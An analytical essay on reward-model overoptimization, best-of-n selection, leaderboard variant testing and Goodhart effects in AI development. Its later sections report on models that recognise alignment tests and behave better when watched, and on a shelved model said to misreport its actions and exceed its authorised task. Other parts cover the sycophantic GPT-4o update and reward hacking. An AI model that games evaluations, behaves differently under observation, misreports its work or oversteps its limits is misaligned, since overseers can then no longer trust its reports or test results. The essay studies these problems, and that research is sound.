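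The failures also depend on which model wrote the programs being scored. When Eurus scored programs by Llama 3 8B, its top four were 13.0 points better than average, but with programs by Claude 3 Haiku they were 12.7 points worse. The other five reward models in the table also picked well from some models' programs and badly from others'. A firm that has tested a reward model on one model's programs should therefore hesitate to trust it on another's.

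Compared with other wrong programs, the wrong programs with high scores were about 13% longer, had three more lines, and more often included a description of the function and an explanation outside the code. They were also slightly more likely to be valid Python. Gui and colleagues don't claim that this polish caused the high scores. If it did, this would be a natural example of an error that comes from a trait of the option.

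### How far the rarity of failures can be trusted

Gui and colleagues found no failures outside programming when they looked at the top four answers. This is evidence because their method can detect failures. They included a deliberately crude scoring rule based on verbosity, and its top four answers were worse than average on all five tasks. It is less certain that failures are limited to programming, because when they looked at the top two answers instead, one combination on the science questions also turned negative.

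The pools were also small. A fault that affects one answer in 1,000 can change the accuracy of best-of-32 by at most about 3 percentage points, but it can change that of best-of-256 by up to 23. The PPE results therefore provide almost no evidence about the rare, large errors that worry the pessimists, and the MATH-500 and GSM8K results provide only a little more. All the tasks also have checkable answers. Developers need reward models most for qualities that programs can't check, such as helpfulness, and errors may be more severe there.

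Khalaf and colleagues describe a rise followed by a fall as an inevitable property of best-of-n and similar methods, but their theorem also allows a steady rise. In these experiments, curves that rise or level off are far more common than curves that clearly turn down. In 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed a more cautious selection rule whose results should keep improving as n grows. Gui and colleagues couldn't test it on the PPE answers because the collection doesn't record how probable each answer was under the model that wrote it.

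### When developers train on the score

Picking the best of n answers can multiply the probability of any particular answer by at most n. An answer that the original model would give once in a million tries stays very rare under best-of-64. Training has no such limit, because each step starts from the model produced by the last one. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the original model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas doubling n in best-of-n adds at most 0.7 nats.

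In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning looked milder than best-of-n at equal KL divergence, because its gains and later losses both came at higher divergences. But KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the methods, since a model can change in many ways that affect neither score. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' gold scores were much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold at first, then reached a higher peak gold score. The danger of training seems to come more from how far it can push the proxy score than from the effect of a given rise in that score on quality.

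Gao and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard, a KL divergence penalty. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping training early. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' doubts about the penalty, although Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

A more recent experiment gives an extreme example of a score diverging from the goal. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions from 16 tasks. Their proxy was a formula they wrote by hand, which rewarded case citations, legal jargon and length but ignored whether the answer was right. They also tracked a true reward, which they didn't use in training. It gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

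In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers, while the true reward stayed close to zero. On 320 test questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The true reward barely changed because it gives a model that never answers the same score as one that answers by tossing a coin. Under this scoring, the model fell only from 0.10 to about 0.04. If Sahoo and Shenk had reported only the true reward, the model would have seemed to have learned nothing, when it had become almost useless.

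The collapse came partly from a length limit. Responses could be no longer than 256 tokens, and the instructions asked for the answer on the last line. The proxy rewarded longer responses up to about 308 words, which is more than would fit, so the trained model wrote up to the limit and was often cut off before it gave an answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell how much of the collapse comes from this and how much from a learned habit of not committing to an answer. They suggest rerunning the trained model with a higher limit. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%, but only about 35 responses contained an answer, and on a smaller test set this accuracy fell. The experiment also used only one training run.

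This is evidence that training can wreck a model when the proxy leaves out what matters, which is the mechanism behind the third view. It is much weaker evidence about learned reward models, because no developer who cared about correct answers would expect this formula to track them. It also doesn't show that training is necessary for the damage. The original model already gave no usable answer one time in ten, and if those responses were also the longest, best-of-64 under the same formula would have picked them very often.

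Training may be worse than best-of-n in kind as well as in degree. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose that a reward model compresses many human aims into one number, so very different answers can get the same score. Strong optimisation then finds the answers for which a high score is easier to get than real quality. They add that when developers update the reward model and the language model in turn, the two can end up with the same blind spots. Best-of-n with a fixed model can't cause this, because nothing in the model changes. Wang and colleagues offer their account as a hypothesis. It fits the legal experiment well, but it would fit almost any failure of a proxy, so it does little to help predict which reward models will fail.

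Fresh human labels might limit the damage. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting training into k rounds and training a new reward model before each one. This adds the term βd·ln(k) to their formula, which offsets part of the loss they ascribe to the extremal effect but leaves the regressional part unchanged. They didn't test the calculation, which assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances from each round can be summed.

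### A measurement that would separate the views

Present evidence best supports the optimistic view for picking among a few dozen answers with a reward model that suits the task. Its prediction of steady gains has weaker support, since most of the measured curves on mathematics flattened long before n = 256. The heavy-tail view has the least direct support, because the scores Kwa and colleagues examined were mostly light-tailed and the clearest failures involve top scorers that are worse than average. The third view explains those failures best, although in most of them the score was already misleading for ordinary answers.

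A decisive test would need people to judge the highest-scoring answers in very large pools, on tasks without a checkable answer. The work would be manageable because people would judge only a few answers from each pool. For example, researchers could generate 1,000 answers to each of 500 prompts and score them all with a current reward model. For each prompt, experts would then judge four answers without seeing the scores: a random one and the highest-scoring answers among 10, 100 and all 1,000. This would take at most 2,000 judgements. If the experts marked each answer as good or bad, the test could detect differences of roughly six percentage points in the share marked good.

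If the winners among 1,000 were better than the winners among 100, the optimistic view would hold at least up to 1,000 answers. If the winners among 1,000 were worse than the random answers, the errors would have to depend on quality. If they were worse than the winners among 100 but still better than the random answers, either pessimistic view could be right. To tell those two views apart, the experts would also have to judge a broad sample of ordinary answers, which would show whether bad answers get larger errors than good ones.

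Even this test, like all the experiments described here, would involve choosing among answers. The firm in the running example chooses among trained models, and 1,000 models are far more expensive to produce than 1,000 answers.

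## Whether the point of failure can be found in advance

If harder selection eventually does harm, a developer could keep raising n and stop when results get worse. That works only if the decline is noticeable before it does serious damage. Some researchers think it may not be, and argue that developers should stop early on principle. Much of the disagreement is about how well a test at one strength of selection predicts results at greater strengths.

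### What a finite pool can reveal

The highest-scoring of n candidates falls in the top 1/n of all possible candidates by score about 63% of the time, and in the top 3/n about 95% of the time. Its expected quality therefore depends mainly on the calibration curve in that narrow band. A firm that picks from small pools learns little about the narrower band that matters for large pools.

Gui and colleagues prove a lemma that puts a number on this. Suppose two audits have the same calibration curve except among the top share δ of scores. Then the expected quality of their best-of-n winners differs by at most

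(range of the goal) · (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ) ≤ (range of the goal) · nδ

The chance that at least one of the n candidates falls in the top share δ is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. A defect in that top share can affect the choice only if a candidate falls there. The defect therefore has almost no visible effect while n is far below 1/δ, but it dominates the choice once n is well above 1/δ.

For example, suppose that in an audit the expected goal value equals the candidate's rank, from 0 to 1, but the top 0.1% of scorers are worthless.

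| Candidates drawn (n) | Chance that the pool contains a top-0.1% scorer | Winner's expected goal, no defect | Winner's expected goal, with defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 6% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The best pool size is 31, far below 1/δ = 1,000. With 31 candidates the firm already has an excellent one, so another candidate adds little except a further 0.1% chance of a worthless winner. The decline beyond 31 can begin well before anyone notices it, though the early losses are small. If winners turned out good or bad with these probabilities, the firm would have to check about 4,000 winners at n = 31 and another 4,000 at n = 64 to detect the difference reliably.

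Gui and colleagues also prove that good results up to some pool size never rule out a collapse at larger sizes. For any pool size and margin of error, another calibration curve gives the same results within that margin but eventually falls back to the average as the pool grows. Suppose the firm knows its results at n = 64 to within 1% of the goal's range. A defect in the top 0.015% of scores would change those results by less than 1%, yet at n = 6,400 the pool would contain a defective candidate 62% of the time. They advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

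This shows what is possible but not how often it happens. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, for example, did hold far beyond the range they used to choose it.

Doubling the number of candidates can at most double the chance of picking a faulty one. The best-scoring of 2n candidates is also the best-scoring in its half of the pool, so it can be faulty only if at least one half has a faulty winner. If best-of-64 picks a faulty option 2% of the time, best-of-128 does so at most 4% of the time. A developer who doubles n and checks the winners at each step therefore can't go from a very low failure rate to a high one in a single step.

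Checking winners is practical when the options are generated answers. If 59 independent winners are all sound, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of winners are faulty. At n = 64 this takes 3,776 generated answers but only 59 human judgements. The firm that chooses among trained models would need 3,776 models. It has one pool and one winner, so it can hardly raise n in steps and check the winners at each step.

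### Setting a cap from labelled options

When someone knows the true quality of every option in a pool, that pool gives an estimate of the winner's quality for every smaller n. Let c_j be the quality of the option with the j-th lowest score among K options. The expected quality of the best of n is then

V(n) = Σ c_j · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n), summed from j = n to K

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that option j has the highest score among n options drawn from the pool. If the calibration curve has a single peak, the developer can stop at the first n where one more candidate no longer helps, because no larger n will do better.

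The n that looks best on one set of data does so partly by luck, so Gui and colleagues split the labelled data in two. On the first half they compute the tail excess, which is the average quality of the top scorers minus the average quality of all options. If the tail excess is negative, they cap n at the value that did best on that half; otherwise they don't cap it. They then measure the gain from the cap on the second half, and repeat the procedure with the halves swapped.

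They tried this on the 65 PPE pairings of a reward model and a task, again comparing the top four answers with all 32. The caps raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six pairings with a negative excess and by 0.85 points across all 65, relative to always picking from 32. Soft selection, which picks at random but favours higher-ranked answers, gained about as much.

The tail excess also predicted well where a cap would clearly help, scoring 0.983 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But plain rank accuracy scored 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. In this collection, a developer could have found most of these cases with rank accuracy alone, perhaps because most of the failing reward models already ranked ordinary answers badly.

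The rule can leave n too high, because it caps n only when the top scorers are worse than average. In the faulty audit described earlier, where the top 1% of candidates refuse every request, the top eighth is still 0.37 better than average. The rule would therefore leave n at 32, where the winner's expected goal value is 0.70, although nine or ten candidates would give 0.81. Calculating the best n directly from the formula for V(n) would avoid this error.

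Finding the point of failure this way requires labels for the true quality of options from the same source as those the developer will later choose from. Averaging over prompts can also mislead. If selection stops helping early on easy prompts and late on hard ones, the average curve may have several peaks, and stopping at the first would be premature.

### Plotting the scores of bad options

An easier check uses only options known to be bad. If they are all equally bad, their scores differ only because of error, so the distribution of their scores has the same shape as the error distribution. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of bad options that score above a threshold t against t. A curve that keeps getting steeper indicates normal errors, a straight line indicates exponential errors, and a curve that flattens out indicates heavy-tailed errors.

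Exponential and heavy-tailed errors are hard to tell apart until the scores are very high. The table gives the expected number of bad options, out of 500, whose error exceeds each value.

| Error distribution | Above 2 | Above 3 | Above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 11 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 34 | 12 | 5 |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 35 | 14 | 7 |

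With 500 bad options, a developer can easily tell normal errors from exponential or heavy-tailed ones, but has little chance of telling the last two apart, and so can't predict whether results will level off or decline.

Reading the plot this way also relies on good and bad options having the same distribution of errors. In the earlier example where bad candidates had noisier scores, their errors were normally distributed, so the plot would have looked reassuring even though the winner of 640 was good only 14% of the time. To catch this, the developer also needs the scores of known good options. Gui and colleagues show that for any yes-or-no goal and any distribution of errors, whether harder selection helps depends on the ratio used in that example, which is the density of a score among good options divided by its density among bad ones. If this ratio falls at the highest scores, harder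 selection will start to favour bad options. Stretching the scale of the scores doesn't change the ratio, but it can turn a steepening line on the plot into a flat one. However, estimating the ratio at the extremes takes many labelled options with extreme scores, which are scarce.

### Selecting more cautiously

A developer can avoid having to find the breaking point by using a selection rule that does limited damage wherever that point lies. Best-of-n favours high scores more strongly with every added candidate. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) propose a pessimistic rule that fixes the strength of this preference in advance. The rule weights each answer roughly in proportion to its score, then uses the n samples to draw an answer with the resulting probabilities. An answer that scores 1.0 is about twice as likely to be chosen as an equally common one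 that scores 0.5. Drawing more samples makes the result follow these probabilities more closely, without increasing the preference for high scores.

The reason for this caution is a bound on error. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores over ordinary answers. After selection, the average size of the error is at most

√(1 + χ²) · ε

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how unevenly selection changes the answers' probabilities. For best-of-n the square root equals n/√(2n − 1), which is 5.7 at n = 64 and 17.9 at n = 640. If ε is 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, the winner's average error could therefore be as large as 0.23 with 64 answers and 0.72 with 640. Ordinary noise does far less harm than this, but a developer who doesn't know what the errors are like can't count on that. The pessimistic rule penalises χ² directly. Zhang and colleagues note that the Rényi divergence of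 order 2, one of the penalties they favour for training, is simply ln(1 + χ²).

Huang and colleagues prove that their pessimistic rule achieves the best guarantee possible in their framework and doesn't deteriorate as n grows beyond a point set by the strength of the penalty. On grade-school math problems with a reward model called OASST, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, but the pessimistic rule's accuracy didn't fall.

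However, to set the penalty well, the developer has to know roughly how large ε is, and rare errors are easy to miss. If the scores are perfect except that one answer in 1,000 gets the top score when it deserves the bottom one, ε is 0.032. A random sample of 500 labelled answers has a 61% chance of containing no such answer. If it contains none, the reward model will look flawless and the developer will choose too weak a penalty.

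Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to choose the degree of caution separately for each prompt. Their method needs no labels when it selects. It scales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and then estimates κ in the formula

P(score is within g of the maximum) ≈ g^(1/κ)

with the Hill estimator, a standard way to judge a tail from its most extreme observations. If κ is 4, 56% of answers score within 0.1 of the maximum. If κ is 1/4, only one in 10,000 does. Hsu and colleagues call the crowded case heavy-tailed, although a score with an upper limit can't be heavy-tailed in the usual sense. When high scores are rare, their method weights answers almost exponentially by score, which comes close to best-of-n. When high scores are common, it moves towards the proportional weights of the pessimistic rule. That seems sensible, because small errors can easily decide the order among crowded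 scores.

They report better results than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human-preference tests. But the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether high scorers are good. Two reward models could produce identical sets of scores, one ranking the best answers highest and the other ranking the worst highest, and the method would treat them alike. Gui and colleagues found that a different label-free measure, the spread of the top scores, predicted the usefulness of a cap worse than chance, at 0.355. They couldn't test Best-of-Tails itself, because PPE lacks the information needed to scale the scores.

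### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler form of caution in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the options by score and draws one at random from the top share q. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, the one from which the options came. For any cost that is never negative, therefore,

expected cost after selection ≤ (expected cost under the base distribution) / q

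With q = 10%, a fault that affects one option in 1,000 affects at most one pick in 100, even if every faulty option gets the top score. This guarantee doesn't require labels, independence or any assumption about tails.

Best-of-10 offers the same guarantee, since it also can't make any option more than ten times as likely. But in the audit that is half luck, the quantilizer's random pick from the top 10% has an expected quality of 1.24 standard deviations, compared with 1.09 for the best of ten.

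Picking at random from the top 10% sacrifices quality when nothing is wrong, since the best of 640 candidates in that audit would then average 2.20. With the earlier bug, which strikes one candidate in 1,000 at random, such a pick still averages about 1.23, slightly more than the best of 640 but less than the best of 64. A firm with only a moderate pool would therefore do better to take the top scorer.

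The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. If an ordinary option has a one in 100 chance of causing a disaster, a pick from the top 10% may have a one in ten chance. Choosing q also requires estimating the expected harm from an ordinary option. When that harm comes from very rare disasters, a finite sample may contain none.

### The argument for a limit on principle

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimisation without waiting for signs of failure. Training never fully achieves the written objective, because data, model size and computing time are finite, and that objective never fully captures what the developers want. They take results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka to suggest that the effect of strong optimisation depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the objective and the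 goal, relative to the tail of the goal itself. Since nobody can write the goal as a formula, they conclude that nobody can know these tails or locate the breaking point in advance. They recommend stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

One step in this argument is weak because people can judge particular outcomes without a formula for what they want, and labelled pools give information about the calibration curve over the range they cover. Beyond that range, the finite-pool result of Gui and colleagues supports the conclusion for a different reason. The argument also gives no figure for the limit. If the breaking point can't be known, neither can the safety margin, so a given limit might be far too strict or already too loose.

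The argument depends mostly on a further premise, that highly optimised systems would resist correction, making failure irreversible. A bad answer from best-of-128 does little harm, and the developer can go back to best-of-64. If the first visible failure were a loss of control, nobody could go back, and the advice to stop when trouble shows would be useless. Maier and colleagues are also mainly concerned with training, where the doubling argument doesn't apply.

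Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with theorems. They consider an agent that pursues a fixed proxy for the goal, and they compare it with uninformed behaviour, chosen without knowledge of the environment or the goal. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In their "Goldilocks" theorem, the agent starts from P₀, an even mix of the best uninformed behaviours, and picks the mix P that maximises

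λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. The theorem holds if some of these starting behaviours may really be better than others. Then, however little information about the goal the designer can convey, there is a proxy within that limit and a pressure λ above zero with which the agent does better than uninformed behaviour.

This works because when the pressure λ is very low, the gain is approximately λ times the covariance between proxy and goal over the starting behaviours, so a slightly informative proxy is enough for a positive gain. But the theorem only guarantees that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. It doesn't establish that any particular proxy is suitable or provide a way to find λ.

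The claim that unlimited pressure ends in catastrophe comes from a separate theorem, which sets a lower bound on how many bits of information about the goal a safe proxy must contain. The bound is the product of two factors, one that grows as safe outcomes get rarer and one that grows as any given outcome gets harder to bring about. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective would achieve about 0.001, and even a capable agent could bring about any given outcome only one time in a billion. The bound is then about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is within reach of a large company. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures because they suppose that describing a single safe outcome could take terabytes. Their bound also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about others, or at most about others in the same cluster. Real reward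 models do generalise, if imperfectly, so the theorem defines the risk precisely but doesn't show that actual proxies fall below the bound.

### Improving the proxy instead

An obvious reply is that developers should spend their effort on a better proxy and keep selecting hard. Huang and colleagues provide some support for this. They prove that for every selection rule there are cases where it falls short of a chosen standard by at least

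¼ · √(C · ε²)

where C measures how rare the standard's answers are under the base model. If the standard is a random pick from the best 1% of answers, C is 100, and with ε = 0.04 the shortfall is at least 0.1. More cautious selection can't remove this floor. A more accurate reward model lowers it, and so does a base model that gives good answers more often.

The example with the bug supports the same conclusion. With one faulty score in 1,000, even the best pool size gives an expected quality of 1.61. If a better audit made the bug ten times rarer, the firm could draw 640 candidates and expect a quality of 2.06. With 10,000 candidates, though, the winner's expected quality would fall to about 1.00, so a firm that responded to every improvement by selecting that much harder would end up no safer.

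Developers can also repair only the errors they know about. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They suggest updating the proxy continually, with the designer giving feedback while the agent acts and the agent asking about outcomes it is unsure of. For best-of-n, developers can get much of this feedback by checking the winners, since harmful overrating is most likely among the highest scorers. They can use the same labels to set a cap and to retrain the reward model.

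### Evidence that would decide it

To test whether breaking points are predictable, researchers could label pools of 100 answers for many reward models and tasks, record forecasts of how good the top-scoring answer would be at n = 10,000, and then have experts judge those answers. If the forecasts nearly always held, including the forecasts of decline, developers could reasonably keep increasing n until they saw signs of trouble. If quality often collapsed without warning, a fixed limit on n would be the better choice. Even 300 correct forecasts in a row would only show, with 95% confidence, that unforeseen collapses happen less than about 1% of the time. That is good enough for choosing answers to mathematics problems, but it might not be for a system whose first serious failure nobody could reverse.

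Choosing between a better proxy and weaker selection requires comparing them with equal resources. Two teams would get the same reward model and the same number of expert judgements. One team would use the judgements to retrain the reward model and would keep selecting at full strength. The other would use them to set a cap on selection. Experts who didn't know which team had picked an answer would then compare the results. The teams would have to repeat this over several rounds, because the first round of retraining would probably remove the easiest errors, and the case for a cap depends on the errors that remain.

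## How strongly developers select among their own models

A developer that trains 30 versions of a model and releases the top scorer applies log2(30), or about 5 bits, of selection. At that strength, a fault that occurs in one version in 1,000 seldom matters, but a fault that occurs in one in ten has a 96% chance of appearing in at least one of the 30 versions.

Developers can easily undercount the bits, because the score has often influenced earlier decisions too. Suppose the developer made ten choices about the training recipe, one at a time, by keeping whichever of two options did better on the same audit. Those choices could add as many as ten more bits, since they pick one of 1,024 possible recipes.

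Training on the score optimizes for it far more strongly than picking among finished models does. Picking one of 30 models carries at most 5 bits of information from the scores into the released model, because there are only 30 possible choices. If the developer trains on 15,000 answers, each graded pass or fail, the grades can supply up to 15,000 bits. The legal model in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment became almost useless after about that many scored answers. Training probably never reaches this limit, but it can turn a fault that was too rare to appear among 30 versions into a common one.

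### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Outsiders have counted a developer's candidates on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, converts the votes into scores. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They found 10 unreleased variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to launch its Llama 4 models. Including a separate leaderboard for images, Meta had 43. Developers could test such variants privately and publish only the best score. If all of Meta's variants competed for one place, Meta applied between 4.8 and 5.4 bits of selection. The true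 figure is probably lower, because Llama 4 was a family of models.

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants and publishing the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. The gain depends on how much the variants differ, and their appendix gives two cases with 50 variants and 3,000 votes per variant. If the variants are identical, luck in the voting lifts the best score 17.7 points above their shared true score. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best score is about 56 points above the average. Both figures use √(2 ln n) to approximate the expected maximum, which is too high for pools of this size. The exact expected maximum gives about 14 and 47 points.

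In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimates the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the effect disappears as new votes arrive. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the simulation mixes this luck with real differences between variants, and argue that finding the best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

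The normal model supports the operators here. With 3,000 votes, luck has a standard deviation of about 6 points. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, k is 0.91, so about 43 of the winner's 47 points are a real gain in how often voters prefer it and the other 4 are luck.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores don't differ by more than chance would explain. But a developer can still benefit from chance by publishing only the higher score. If the reported margins of roughly 20 points are 95% intervals, choosing the better of two identical copies gains about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that chance is less likely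 to explain.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Most of Singh's team work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. They disagree more about whether voters' preferences are the goal than about the arithmetic. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes the operators as saying that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". That is true as long as people vote for the answers that serve them best. More votes reduce the effect of luck, but if voters are too easily impressed by a confident tone, a confident variant keeps its advantage however many people vote.

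Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Picking the best of three is 1.6 bits of selection, and if the variants were identical, the winner's score would be inflated by about 5 points through luck.

They also measured the effect of training on Arena data. They fine-tuned the same small model on three mixtures of data and compared the results with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the leaderboard. Without Arena data, the model won 23.5% of the comparisons. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%, while its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. On the Arena's scale, the change in win rate would equal about 200 points, four times the simulated gain from picking the best of 20 variants. The conversion is rough because a language model judged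 the answers, and LMArena objects that ArenaHard doesn't represent the Arena. Even so, three training runs without any tuning produced a much larger gain than a long search among finished models probably would.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

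OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that training for the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

Before the release, results from the standard tests of behaviour generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' doubts and launched the update, which it now says was "the wrong call".

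The launch decision was a choice between yes and no, which is at most one bit of selection. Most of the selection pressure had come earlier, from training and from choosing which changes to combine. The A/B test was also a poor check on that training. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, among other measures, in such tests, so it was judging the model partly by a signal it had just trained the model to improve. If agreeing too readily earns a thumbs-up, it raises both the training reward and the A/B test result.

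The testers' impressions were vaguer and came from far fewer people, but their doubts were more informative than the users' approval because OpenAI hadn't trained the model to please the testers. This account comes from OpenAI, which calls its diagnosis of the training an early assessment. Still, a company has little reason to invent warnings that it ignored. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour, even when the A/B results are good.

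### When the proxy is an alignment test

An alignment test puts a model in situations where it could deceive people or exceed its authority, and scores how well it behaves. A model that recognises the situation as a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Suppose 90% of the firm's candidates are sound, and their test scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 10% recognise the test and behave well in response, so their scores have mean 1 and the same standard deviation. They behave worse than the sound candidates when they interact with real users.

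What a score s reveals about a candidate again depends on a ratio of densities, known as the likelihood ratio. Here it compares candidates that recognise the test with sound ones:

exp(−(s − 1)²/2) / exp(−s²/2) = exp(s − 1/2)

Before the test, the odds that a candidate will recognise it are 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives the odds after the test. At a score of 0, the ratio is 0.61 and the chance that the candidate recognises the test drops from 10% to 6%. At a score of 2, the ratio is 4.5 and the chance is 33%. The chance reaches 50% at a score of 2.7 and 79% at a score of 4. Because the ratio keeps rising with the score, higher-scoring candidates are more likely to recognise the test.

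| Candidates drawn (n) | Selection in bits | Chance that the winner recognises the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 29% |
| 30 | 4.9 | 40% |
| 64 | 6.0 | 48% |
| 640 | 9.3 | 68% |

If one candidate in ten has an advantage of one standard deviation, five bits of selection quadruple the risk, even without a rare bug or a heavy tail.

A longer test reduces the effect of luck, but it can also make a firm more likely to pick a candidate that recognises the test. Suppose the sound candidates' scores differ only by luck, and the firm makes the test four times as long. The standard deviation of the luck halves, but recognising the test is still worth one point, which is now two standard deviations. The chance that the best scorer of 64 recognises the test then rises from 48% to about 87%, because a sound candidate is less likely to win by luck.

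More selection helps when the ratio falls as the score rises. Some models might behave worse when they recognise a test, because nothing they do there has real consequences. If these candidates score 1 point lower than sound ones on average, the ratio is exp(−s − 1/2), and fewer than 1% of winners among 64 candidates would be of this kind. So a firm that knows some of its candidates recognise the test also has to know how recognition changes their scores before it can tell whether to select harder.

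Recognition must also differ between candidates to affect the choice. If every candidate recognises the test and gains one point from doing so, the firm will overrate the winner but still pick the same candidate.

A model that behaves well in a test so that its developer will release it fits the definition of adversarial Goodhart. A model without that motive would have the same advantage if it had simply learned to be careful in settings that look like tests.

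### How well models recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), from the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, directly measured how well language models recognise tests. They showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange was likely to come from a benchmark. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

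The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Of the 12, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Anthropic's models rose from 0.76 to 0.89, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, though Anthropic has since released newer models.

These figures measure what a model can detect when asked directly, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what it detects unprompted. The public transcripts of real use may also differ from a company's actual traffic. The identity of the model that wrote the transcripts explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed.

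Some evidence on whether models recognise tests unprompted comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's testing. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rates of test awareness and of reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such awareness significantly more often than earlier models had. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, evidence from inside that model suggested that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural audits.

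Selection depends more on differences between candidates than on the overall rate, and training can produce such differences. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that voiced test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. If the firm's candidates include several stopping points from one training run, they could differ widely in how often they recognise the audit.

Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test awareness changed the models' behaviour on safety tests. So recognising a test can affect a model's score. But none of these measurements gives the likelihood ratio for a developer's own candidates. To estimate it, the developer would have to compare each candidate's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, or at least in situations the candidate can't distinguish from real use.

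### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

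Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was also less prone to what OpenAI calls model laziness, or giving up when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. A developer that chose among versions only by how many tasks they finished might therefore favour those that exceed their limits.

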